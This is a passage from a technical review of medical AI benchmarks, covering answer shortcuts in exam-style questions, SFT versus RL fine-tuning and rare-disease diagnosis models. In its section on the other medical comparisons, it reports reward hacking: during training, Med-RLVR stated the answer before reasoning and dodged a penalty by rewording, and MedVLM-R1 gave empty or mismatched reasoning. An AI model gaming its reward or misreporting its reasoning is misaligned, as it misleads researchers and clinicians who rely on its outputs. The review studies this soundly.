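Wang and colleagues built MedQA-MM from three of the collections (MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU). They removed or repaired questions with known shortcuts, selected questions that were difficult and depended on the image, and kept 22.6% of the 4,432 candidates.

Without the image, accuracy fell to 5.21%, far below the 20% or more that guessing would give. A model that only lacks information should score near chance, so the low figure is probably due to the selection, which favoured questions that models get wrong without the image. For the same reason, the 26.59% accuracy with full input is not a reliable estimate of how well models read medical images.

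MedQA-MM also has problems. When medical reviewers examined 70 wrong answers, they traced 36 to failures of vision or reasoning and 29 to faults in the question or its data. Reviewers checked only samples of the edits, so some flawed repairs may remain. Cues in the images are harder to remove than cues in the wording. Across the six collections, the researchers found 65 questions where text in the image gave away or strongly suggested the answer, and they could edit only 15 of them without damaging the question. They describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free.

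### When the correct answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six general models on text questions from MedQA. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers", then kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. The models answered both the original and altered versions with instructions to reason step by step.

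All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.88% to 42.65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

The altered version requires a harder judgement than the original, so a model that truly reasons could still do worse on it. Bedi and colleagues argue that such a model should do equally well on both because the clinical reasoning is the same. But in the original, a model only has to find the best of four options, while in the altered version it has to be confident that the other three are all wrong. In their published example, the answer they removed was "Reassurance", so a model had to reject every specific course of action on offer.

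Models may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is seldom correct in exams. That would also be a test-taking habit, but a different one from spotting the correct option by its wording. The study did not test doctors on the same 68 questions, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from the format itself. The two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which fits either explanation.

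Current models also score lower on clinical cases than on exam questions. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 172 questions from the Spanish specialty-training exam and 70 written cases. Most of the cases were published reports of rare rheumatic diseases or of conditions that doctors must distinguish from those diseases. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.4% on the exam questions and 76.9% on the 52 cases that listed the correct diagnosis among the options.

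The 22.5-point drop from exam to cases may have causes other than the exam's wording. The cases had 5 to 18 options instead of 4 or 5, and covered more difficult diseases. The options were also diagnoses that AI systems had proposed for the same cases in an earlier study, so many of the wrong ones were mistakes that such systems are prone to make.

Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (2026) describes an orthopaedic benchmark of 1,245 cases that has a similar problem. The best models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions and about 60% on open-ended tasks, but the open-ended tasks also required them to combine text with images.

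### An exam on an invented organ

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, wanted questions that no model could answer from memory, so a physician invented a gland called the Glianorex, with its own anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each turned the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all, in English and French.

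Without seeing the textbooks, the models averaged 63.8% on the exam, compared with 25% for guessing. Two physicians, also without the textbooks, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when given only the options. One of its answers included the reasoning that highly specific options are often correct in exams when the others are generic. Length does not seem to have been the cue, since the options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the rest.

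This exam clearly permits shortcuts, but some of the success may come from fair inference. One question describes a man who works nights, exercises little, eats poorly and often drinks alcohol. The correct option includes a plan for his body clock, exercise, a dietary supplement and giving up alcohol. A reader who has never heard of the Glianorex can match that treatment to that patient. The physicians' scores suggest that people can answer few of the questions this way, although both physicians said they had resorted to guessing.

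A bigger limitation is that language models wrote the questions, and these models may leave patterns in the correct options that other language models detect and people don't. The models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only 29.71% from the options alone on the six existing collections. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the models and the number of options differed, but the invented exam may well exaggerate how much the wording of ordinary exams reveals the answers.

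### Whether fine-tuning teaches the shortcut

The results so far show that models can answer exam-style questions without diagnosing. Bedi and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in their editing experiments, tested models as their developers had released them. Without the length cue, the medical model MedGemma-27B lost 9.3 points and the general model Qwen3.5-27B lost 6.5. But the two have different base models, and the 4B versions from the same families lost nearly the same amount (8.0 and 7.8 points).

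Wang and colleagues address this more directly by fine-tuning a model to guess answers without seeing the question or the image. It saw only the options, some facts computed from them (such as which was longest) and the name of the source. They trained Qwen3.5-4B first on about 470,000 records from outside sources, including the MedQA training questions, then on 15,512 from the collections under study. On 3,743 held-out questions, the model scored 38.12%, against 22.13% for random guessing. It scored 51.66% on the *JAMA* questions and 57.78% on MedThinkVQA.

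Without this training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 27.6% from the answer options alone. The comparison is rough, because that figure covers all 7,706 questions and the untrained model did not receive the computed facts or the source's name. But the difference of about ten points suggests that after SFT, a model can use a good deal of information in the options that the base model does not.

The options name diagnoses, so the guesser could have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct, in addition to any cues in the form of the options. Journal quizzes favour striking cases, so a model trained on them might learn to prefer the more unusual diagnosis. That preference would look like skill with rare diseases in the quiz but would mislead in a clinic, where most patients have common diseases.

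The first guesser learned only from the options. Ordinary fine-tuning also includes the question, which usually predicts the answer much better than the options do. Wang and colleagues trained a second guesser, from Qwen3.5-9B, on both questions and options. It scored 53.75%, only about three points more than the untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored without the image. This comparison is just as rough, but it suggests that fine-tuning gains much less from the options when the clinical text is also included.

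The invented organ allows a more direct comparison, because Griot and colleagues tested two medical models alongside their common base model, Mistral-7B. The developers of Meerkat-7B had trained it only on multiple-choice questions, some of them generated from textbooks. Internist-7B had learned from a mixture of general text, medical textbooks and questions. These are the averages over the questions by both writers:

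| Model | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base model) | 57% | 53% |
| Meerkat-7B | 62% | 49% |
| Internist-7B | 63% | 60% |

Neither model can have learned facts about an organ that does not exist, so the gains in English probably came from something else, such as skill at taking exams. Meerkat gained in English and lost in French, as would be expected if it had learned a shortcut tied to English wording, but it might also have lost some of its French during training. Griot and colleagues write that the improvement did not carry over to French, but their figures show this only for Meerkat. Internist gained in both languages, perhaps because it had become better at general medical inference. With 488 questions per language, each difference has a margin of error of about six points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

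None of the exam studies here ran an experiment that would separate a shortcut the model learned from its training data from one the questions only permit. Zech and colleagues did this for X-rays by changing how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data. The equivalent for exam questions would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on the original questions and another on versions without the cue, then compare how much each model's accuracy depends on the cue. Berger and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on different answer formats, which changes what the model must write but leaves the cues in the questions.

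## The case that training on answers is itself at fault

Four 2025 papers on medical models (Med-R1, MedVLM-R1, GMAI-VL-R1 and Med-RLVR) argue that SFT steers a model towards shortcuts and that RL on the same questions does so much less. If the training method makes that much difference, flawed images and leaky exam questions are not the whole problem.

Lai and colleagues, who built Med-R1, argue that SFT ties the image and question directly to a final answer, so the model can learn any pattern that leads to the right answer, and superficial patterns are often the easiest to learn. Developers could add written reasoning to the training answers, but experienced doctors would have to write or check it, which costs too much at scale. RL needs only the answer key, because the model writes its own reasoning.

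RL also rewards correct letters reached by luck or through irrelevant cues, so the argument needs a further reason why RL would do better. One possible reason is that sound reasoning works on more questions than guessing does, and so earns rewards more often. RL may also do less damage because it mostly strengthens answers the model already produces. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which RL-trained models stayed closer to their base models than SFT-trained ones did.

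### How GRPO works

Three of the four models used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Med-RLVR used an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO compares the model's answers with each other instead:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question: four in Med-R1, six in MedVLM-R1, seven in GMAI-VL-R1.
2. A rule scores each answer. Med-R1 gives one point for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, and one for the correct letter.
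3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It updates the model to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Two limits keep the model from drifting. For each answer *i*, let *ρᵢ* be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and *Aᵢ* its advantage. GRPO maximises the group average of

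min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *Aᵢ*) − *β* × (distance from the base model)

The clip function holds *ρᵢ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so making a good answer much more probable in a single step does not raise the objective any further. The last term penalises the model for moving away from where it started, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

One of Lai and colleagues' examples shows a CT scan of the abdomen and asks for the abnormality. The options are pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract) and osteoporosis, and the correct one is urolithiasis. Suppose the model writes these four answers:

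| Invented answer | Format | Letter | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a stone, picks urolithiasis | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Notes only that the scan shows the abdomen, picks urolithiasis | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Describes a shadow on the lung, picks pneumonia | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Picks osteoporosis, omits the tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |

The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The second answer gets the same advantage as the first, even though it never identifies a stone and relies on the other options belonging to the lungs, sinuses and bones. If all four answers had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

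### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

All four medical papers rely on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, on two non-medical tasks. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule in both tests.

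| Test under the changed rule | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, from street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL also did better when the look of the task changed. After training on black suits, accuracy on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

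These differences are large, but they depend on the setup. Every RL run in the table started from a model that had already had some SFT, because the base model's answers rambled too much to score. RL could not repair a model that SFT had badly overfitted. The model also received feedback on its attempts and could revise them, whereas the medical models get one attempt at each answer. With ten rounds of checking, RL improved accuracy under the new card rule by 5.99 points, but with one round the gain was only 0.48.

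Lin and colleagues repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Models trained with SFT again failed when the instructions changed, for instance when they had to write 1 for "up". The researchers then gave the model the new instructions but scored its moves by the old ones, and its success rate in Sokoban nearly returned to its usual level. The model could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore the instructions, because they had been the same in every training example.

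When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during training, models trained with ordinary SFT could follow new ones. Adding written reasoning helped the models with harder puzzles, and with both changes SFT matched or beat RL. These results directly demonstrate a shortcut learned through SFT, and they favour the view that the data are at fault, since neither change altered the training objective. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap with RL.

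Some of SFT's reported failures may also come from stopping training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long written reasoning and found that performance in other fields first fell, then recovered and improved as training continued. The gains depended on good solutions in the data and a capable base model, and the models also became less safe.

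### The gradient argument

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, offer a mathematical reason why SFT might generalise badly. Write *π*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to input *x*, and *y*\* for the answer in the training data. SFT changes the parameters in the direction that raises log *π*(*y*\* | *x*) fastest, the gradient ∇log *π*(*y*\* | *x*). The same direction can be written as an average over answers that the model itself samples:

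∇log *π*(*y*\* | *x*) = average over sampled *y* of [ 1(*y* = *y*\*) × 1/*π*(*y* | *x*) × ∇log *π*(*y* | *x*) ]

The term 1(*y* = *y*\*) is 1 if the sampled answer matches the training answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal because the model samples *y*\* with probability *π*(*y*\* | *x*), which cancels the division by the same number.

The right-hand side has the form of an RL update, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Unlike normal RL, it divides that reward by the model's probability of the answer. An answer with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Wu and colleagues argue that these weights make training unstable and cause the model to overfit the answers to which it gives low probability. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and calls SFT a "degenerate" form of RL.

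Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the token's probability, which cancels the weight. On five mathematics tests, it raised a small model's average score from 15.92% to 31.58%, compared with 18.01% for ordinary SFT.

The weight of 100 is less alarming than it sounds, because the model would sample such an answer only once in 100 tries. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the pull on the correct token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For a token with probability *p*, the pull is 1 − *p* under SFT and *p*(1 − *p*) with the remedy.

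| Probability of the training token | Pull under SFT | Pull with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Improbable answers do pull hardest under SFT, but the pull on the logit can never exceed 1.

Neither group tested rare diagnoses, so applying their findings to rare diseases is an inference. A base model will usually give a rare disease a low probability, so SFT will make large updates to the model from the few cases in the training set. If Wu and colleagues are right, the model may memorise the peculiarities of those patients. But a model that doesn't know a disease needs large updates to learn it, and the remedy nearly removes them.

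The evidence suggests that the second concern is more serious. On factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues warn that their method may work poorly on under-represented subjects. Li and colleagues tried essentially the same change on medical reasoning with four base models. The average scores differed by less than two points, and ordinary SFT scored higher on three of the four. On puzzles unlike anything in pretraining, their best SFT model solved 35.2%, while the alternative solved none.

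RL has a related weakness with diagnoses that a model rarely proposes. If the model names the right disease in 1% of its free-text answers, a group of four answers will include it only about 4% of the time, and the other groups will contain no correct diagnosis to reward. Multiple-choice questions hide this problem because a guess is often right.

### Med-R1

Lai and colleagues ran the largest medical comparison of SFT and RL among these papers. They used the open part of OmniMedVQA, which has 88,996 multiple-choice questions about 82,059 images. The images are of eight types: CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, microscopy, close-up photographs of skin (dermoscopy), photographs of the back of the eye, and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan tissue in cross-section. The training set had 80% of the questions and the test set had the rest. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2-VL-2B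 on each image type and tested every copy on all eight.

Med-R1 averaged 69.91% across the 64 combinations. The same base model averaged 54.07% after SFT and 38.11% with no fine-tuning. Med-R1 also slightly outperformed Qwen2-VL-72B, a model 36 times its size, which scored 68.05% without fine-tuning.

Med-R1's 69.91% average includes the eight combinations in which the training and test images were of the same type, where it scored between 92% and 100%. Without them, its average is about 66.1%. Lai and colleagues report only averages for SFT. If SFT did as well as RL on familiar image types, it scored about 18 points lower on unfamiliar ones, so leaving out the same-type combinations probably doesn't weaken their case. Image type still mattered after RL. The copy trained on ultrasound answered 99.86% of ultrasound questions correctly, while the copies trained on other types answered 49% to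 53% correctly.

Lai and colleagues also trained models on one kind of question and tested them on others. Models trained with RL averaged 74.64% on these tests, and those trained with SFT averaged 63.39%. Models trained with RL on questions other than diagnosis scored about 58% on diagnosis questions, up from 36.53% for the base model. Some of this gain may have little to do with medicine. After RL on anatomy questions alone, the model's accuracy at naming the type of image rose from 59.90% to 98.62%. The base model could probably already identify most of these image types, and RL probably mainly improved its ability to give answers in the expected form.

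The result that fits the theory least well comes from a variant that wrote no reasoning. Lai and colleagues asked it for only the answer letter and gave no accuracy reward if it wrote anything else. It averaged 72.48% across image types, better than the version that reasoned. Across question types it averaged 75.22%, with mixed results for individual combinations. They suggest that, without good medical examples to follow, the model uses reasoning patterns learned from everyday images and invents findings.

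That may be so, but the variant also beat SFT by more than 18 points while writing the same kind of answer, so the freedom to try different lines of reasoning can't explain that lead. With single-letter answers, SFT and RL both raise the probability of the correct letter, and they differ mainly in how much weight each question gets and how far the model may drift. RL may therefore help here by preserving the base model's abilities, which would also fit Chu's results. Lai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

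### The other medical comparisons

Pan and colleagues used the same 600 MRI questions to train MedVLM-R1 and for SFT. *GMAI-VL-R1* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions drawn from 95 public datasets. Its SFT version learned from GPT-4o's rationales as well as the answers, which makes the comparison fairer than one in which only the RL model reasons. *Toward Effective Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Medical VQA in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 questions from another collection, PMC-VQA, and tested only on questions from the same source.

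| Study | Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | MRI (in-distribution) | 61.67% | 94.00% | 95.33% |
| | CT | 50.67% | 54.33% | 70.33% |
| | X-ray | 53.00% | 34.00% | 69.00% |
| Su and colleagues | OmniMedVQA (in-distribution) | 58.41% | 66.34% | 61.01% |
| | GMAI-MMBench, test set | 40.59% | 36.12% | 43.84% |
| | MedXpertQA-MM | 20.30% | 23.55% | 23.80% |
| Zhu and colleagues | PMC-VQA (in-distribution) | 47.29% | 52.00% | 58.04% |

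Su and colleagues' results fit the theory best. SFT scored higher on questions like those in training, and RL scored higher on others. On the diagnosis questions in GMAI-MMBench, accuracy fell from 47.42% to 41.60% after SFT and rose to 50.64% after RL. But RL's lead over SFT nearly disappeared on MedXpertQA-MM, and was only two questions on a further test of 150. The paper also gives two learning rates for SFT, one ten times the other. The higher rate alone could have made the model forget more.

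Zhu and colleagues' result fits less well with the idea that SFT's main fault is learning cues specific to the training source. If that were so, SFT should do well on new questions from that source, but RL beat it there by six points.

The remaining model, Med-RLVR, works on text. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on the MedQA exam questions. RL and SFT did about equally well on MedQA's own test questions, but RL was about eight points better on 818 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The SFT model had learned to answer directly, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of being able to reason before answering.

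Zhang and colleagues also describe reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Partway through training, Med-RLVR began to state the correct option at the start of its reasoning and justify it afterwards. Later it put its reasoning before the section meant for it. When the researchers penalised early statements of the answer, the model revealed it in other wordings. They suspect that multiple-choice questions encourage this because there are so few possible answers.

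MedVLM-R1 behaved similarly. For an MRI scan of a spine, it rejected stomach ulcer and liver cirrhosis because the image showed neither organ, then chose spinal cord disease over nerve compression without giving a reason. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that its reasoning was sometimes empty or pointed to a different answer from the one it gave. Its performance also dropped substantially on questions without answer options. RL can therefore reward test-taking tricks too, and later studies found that it can make a model less general or weaken its use of the image.

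### From a new scan type to a rare disease

None of the four papers breaks down accuracy by how common each disease is. Their benchmarks may well contain rare conditions, but the published averages do not show whether RL helped with them.

A new type of scan and a rare disease pose different problems. When a model trained on CT is used on MRI, the images are unfamiliar, but the diseases and the style of question may stay the same, and the model can often answer by recognising the organ and eliminating options. With a rare disease on a chest X-ray, the image type is familiar, but the model cannot recognise the signs of the disease. Preserving the base model's knowledge would help only if that knowledge includes those signs.

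The papers also don't show which cues SFT learned. Su and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, write only that SFT "likely" relies on shortcuts. None of the four groups withheld the image or edited a suspected cue to test whether the SFT model depended on it more than the RL model did. The SFT model in Pan's study may therefore have done worse on X-rays because it lost some ability to read them, rather than because it relied on a false cue.

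The argument has nevertheless influenced work on uncommon diseases. In *SkinFlow*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Wu and Chu to explain why they trained their model with RL. They tested it on about 200 skin conditions, many of them uncommon. On 1,000 images from a public collection, its first diagnosis was right 29.19% of the time, against 18.24% for GPT-5.2. They did not train an SFT version for comparison, so the lead can't be credited to RL. They also did not separate common from uncommon conditions.

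They do give a practical reason for RL that doesn't depend on shortcuts. Many diseases have several names. SFT penalizes any wording other than the label, whereas their reward accepts synonyms, so a model that writes "shingles" when the label is "herpes zoster" still gets credit.

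## The case that rare conditions are missed for want of examples

The argument for RL assumes that a base model already has useful knowledge of a disease and that SFT damages it. Researchers who build models for rare diseases often assume instead that the model never learned about the disease. Jiang and colleagues name two gaps in current language models, "insufficient rare disease knowledge" and poor clinical reasoning. If missing knowledge is the problem, SFT on the right cases is a remedy, and accuracy on a disease should rise as the model is trained on more examples of it, even when the training method stays the same.

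### How imbalance works without a shortcut

Suppose a training set has 990 cases of condition A and 10 of condition B, and its images contain no misleading cues. A model that minimises the usual loss learns the probability of each condition given the image and how common the condition is in that set. The odds of B before seeing the image are 10 to 990, so by Bayes' rule the model favours B only if the image is more than 99 times as probable under B as under A. If the image is 20 times as probable under B, the model gives B a probability of 17% and answers A.

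That answer is reasonable if one patient in a hundred really has B. It becomes a problem when the model is used in a clinic where B is more common, or when a score such as macro-F1 gives both conditions equal weight.

The standard correction is logit adjustment, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, proposed for data with a long tail. It changes the logit, or raw score, *z* of each condition *y*:

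adjusted *z* = *z* − log(share of *y* in the training set) + log(share of *y* where the model is used)

In the example, the subtraction raises B's score by 4.61 and A's by 0.01. The difference of 4.60 is the logarithm of 99, so it exactly cancels the handicap. The last term then puts in the right background rate. For the image that is 20 times as probable under B, the results are:

| Where the model is used | Share of patients with B | Adjusted probability of B |
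|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training set | 1% | 17% |
| Specialist clinic | 20% | 83% |
| Test set with equal numbers | 50% | 95% |

Developers can also make the correction during training by adding the logarithm of each condition's share of the training examples to its score when they compute the loss. They leave this term out when they use the model. Because the logarithm is lower for a rare condition, the model has to learn to give that condition a higher score to reach the same loss.

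Neither version can teach the model what B looks like. In their slides, Menon and colleagues list two problems with rare classes: models may over-predict the common ones, and it is hard to generalise from a few samples. Logit adjustment addresses the over-prediction. If ten cases were too few for the model to learn the signs of B, its estimate of "20 times as probable" is unreliable, and the correction only rescales that estimate.

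*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with a method of its own on a benchmark of everyday photographs in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. Accuracy was 62.4% on classes with many examples and 26.1% on those with few. Also showing the rare classes more often during training raised their accuracy to 31.4%, but accuracy on the common classes fell to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell too.

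Fine-tuning can worsen the evidence a model has learned to use. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Updating all its parameters improved accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones, even with a loss adjusted for class imbalance. On one benchmark, this gave an overall accuracy of 46.4%, compared with 48.5% when they trained only the final classifier.

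They traced the drop to the model's internal features. After full fine-tuning, new images of a rare class no longer resembled the training images of that class as closely as the correction assumes, so the model underestimated how well they fitted the class. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and having few examples makes it likely. Updating only 0.1% to 2% of the parameters largely avoided it. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) also warns that class counts can be the wrong basis for correction when a model has learned the evidence inaccurately, and instead estimates the bias from the model's own predictions.

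### When memorising a single case helps

Shi's results fit the usual advice to stop a model from fitting its rare examples too closely. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows mathematically that this advice can be wrong when data have a long tail.

Feldman measures how far a model has memorised a case by training with and without it:

memorisation = probability of the right label after training with the case − probability after training without it

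A value near 1 means that the model gets the case right only because it was in the training set.

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 training images, and only one shows a particular form of disease. If the form is so rare that the model will never be given another example, memorising its label gains nothing. If it appears about once in every 50,000 images, a model that has memorised the first example can recognise the next. No one can tell from one image which is true, so a model that ignores all such single cases loses the useful ones along with the useless ones.

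The theorem puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ* × expected number of single cases the model gets wrong

Here *τ* is the average population frequency of a group that appears exactly once in the training data. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training cases, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training cases are then the only one from their group. A method that doesn't fit these cases has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

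Some evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a model can memorise about any one example. Feldman cites a study in which a model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% without the protection. Later work on image classification and language tasks also supports the theory, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

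Memorising training cases can improve a model's performance on new cases, so it is different from overfitting as this field defines it. A large gap between training and test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model would do better if it fitted its rare cases less closely.

However, the theory assumes that learning the label of one case changes the model's answer for other cases of the same group, which may not be true of medical data. If the model remembers a patient by the ruler in the photograph, that learning won't help it diagnose a patient with the same disease but no ruler beside the lesion. With a single case, both the lesion and the ruler predict the label perfectly, so scarcity can itself lead to shortcuts.

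Wrong labels are another difficulty. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common group, comparing it with the others reveals the mistake, and memorising the image can do harm. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that nothing in the data distinguishes a mislabelled image that is the only one of its kind from a useful rare case. The 2025 survey says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

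### DermCase

If scarcity is the problem, SFT on cases of unusual diseases should help. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on skin diseases in *Mind the Rarities*. From 90,849 case reports in 45 dermatology journals, they kept those with suitable licences and no more than four patients each. The resulting dataset, DermCase, has 6,354 cases covering 2,101 conditions. Of these conditions, 1,277 appear only once, so they account for about a fifth of the cases, close to the share in Feldman's example.

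Each question gives the patient's history and test results and refers the model to the images for the skin's appearance. The model must reason step by step and name the disease without a list of options. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and the reference reasoning from the published reports. A dermatologist checked 50 cases and approved 86% of the questions and 90% of the reasoning.

The 22 vision-language models tested named the right disease in between 4% and 26% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned three of them on more than 5,000 cases and tested them on 771 others. They report the gains in relative terms, from which the absolute figures follow:

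| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 15.3% | 29.9% | 96% |
| MedGemma-4B | 13.0% | 32.7% | 152% |
| MedGemma-27B | 26.1% | 39.9% | 53% |

These improvements are large, and each compares the same model before and after SFT. They count against the idea that SFT generally harms diagnosis of unusual cases. A further round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, added less than 0.6% to final accuracy. Even the best fine-tuned model was wrong in six out of ten cases.

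It is less clear that the gains concern rare diseases. The most frequent diagnoses in DermCase are basal cell carcinoma (86 cases), squamous cell carcinoma (83) and psoriasis (78), all of them common. The researchers did not select diseases by prevalence. Journals tend to publish cases of common diseases when something about the patient is unusual, so these cases may still be hard. But the paper does not report accuracy separately for conditions with no training cases, one or many.

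Liu and colleagues also write that MedGemma's accuracy "drops dramatically" from 71.8% on common conditions to 13.0% on rare ones. The 71.8% comes from a task with 79 possible classes, where random guessing would score about 1%. The 13.0% comes from DermCase, where the model has to name the disease without a list to choose from, and where the patients' cases were complicated enough to publish. Any of these differences could account for much of the drop. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to test the model on common and rare diseases in the same format.

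Some of the improvement may also come from learning how the journals present a case. The training and test cases come from the same sources, and the same language model wrote all the questions. In one printed example, the reference answer relies on a biopsy report that already describes the growth as consistent with basal cell carcinoma. A model could learn to answer such cases from the biopsy report without learning anything about the skin.

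### RareArena and RareDxR1

Written cases allow a better test, because there are far more of them. The largest collection in these studies is RareArena, which its creators drew from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. According to Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, it covers more than 4,000 diseases and has two tasks:

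- Screening, with 49,760 cases, stops the report before any diagnostic tests, such as genome sequencing. The model has to suspect the disease from the history and symptoms.
- Confirmation, with 22,901 cases, includes the test results and stops just before the final diagnosis.

In the original scoring, GPT-4o gives two points for the right disease or a synonym and one for a broader category that contains it. Later studies changed the scoring and divided the cases differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

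Jiang and colleagues used 20,901 cases from RareArena to train RareDxR1, a language model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it in stages:

1. They turned rare disease databases and medical papers into questions and answers about definitions, symptoms and other clinical features.
2. They had DeepSeek-R1 diagnose the training cases and kept its reasoning when it was right. When it was wrong, they gave it reference material and other models' opinions and had it correct itself. This produced 138,091 examples of reasoning, and SFT used these together with the questions from the first stage.
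3. They applied RL, moving from easier cases to harder ones and from listing possible diseases to choosing one. They left out cases that the model already always solved after SFT, since these brought almost no further gain.

They also trained versions without some of the stages. The next table gives top-10 recall, the share of test cases in which the right disease is among the model's first ten suggestions.

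| Training | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|
| None (base model, DeepSeek-Distill-14B) | 42.15% |
| RL only | 52.10% |
| SFT only | 62.15% |
| SFT, then RL | 69.27% |

SFT alone gained 20 points, twice as much as RL alone. This fits the scarcity view, because RL can only reward a diagnosis that the model generates, while SFT can supply one it would never generate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT data contained facts from databases and corrected reasoning from a much larger model, and the RL-only version had neither. The table does show that outside knowledge helped and that SFT was an effective way to provide it.

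The researchers then grouped the test cases by how many cases of the disease were in the training set. They compared the version built on Qwen3-14B with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Top-1 recall counts only the first suggestion.

| Training cases of the disease | Test cases | Top-1, DeepSeek-R1 | Top-1, RareDxR1 | Top-10, DeepSeek-R1 | Top-10, RareDxR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
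| 19 or more | 429 | 51.28% | 69.23% | 65.73% | 88.34% |
| 1 to 18 | 544 | 40.99% | 43.38% | 56.62% | 67.46% |
| None | 52 | 19.23% | 28.85% | 28.85% | 50.00% |

RareDxR1's lead over DeepSeek-R1 was greatest for diseases with the most training examples. It got 95 more cases right at the first attempt, and 77 of these came from diseases with at least 19 training cases. We would expect this if accuracy depends on the number of examples. But the diseases with few examples, which most need help, accounted for only 13 of the 95, so this kind of training may do little for them.

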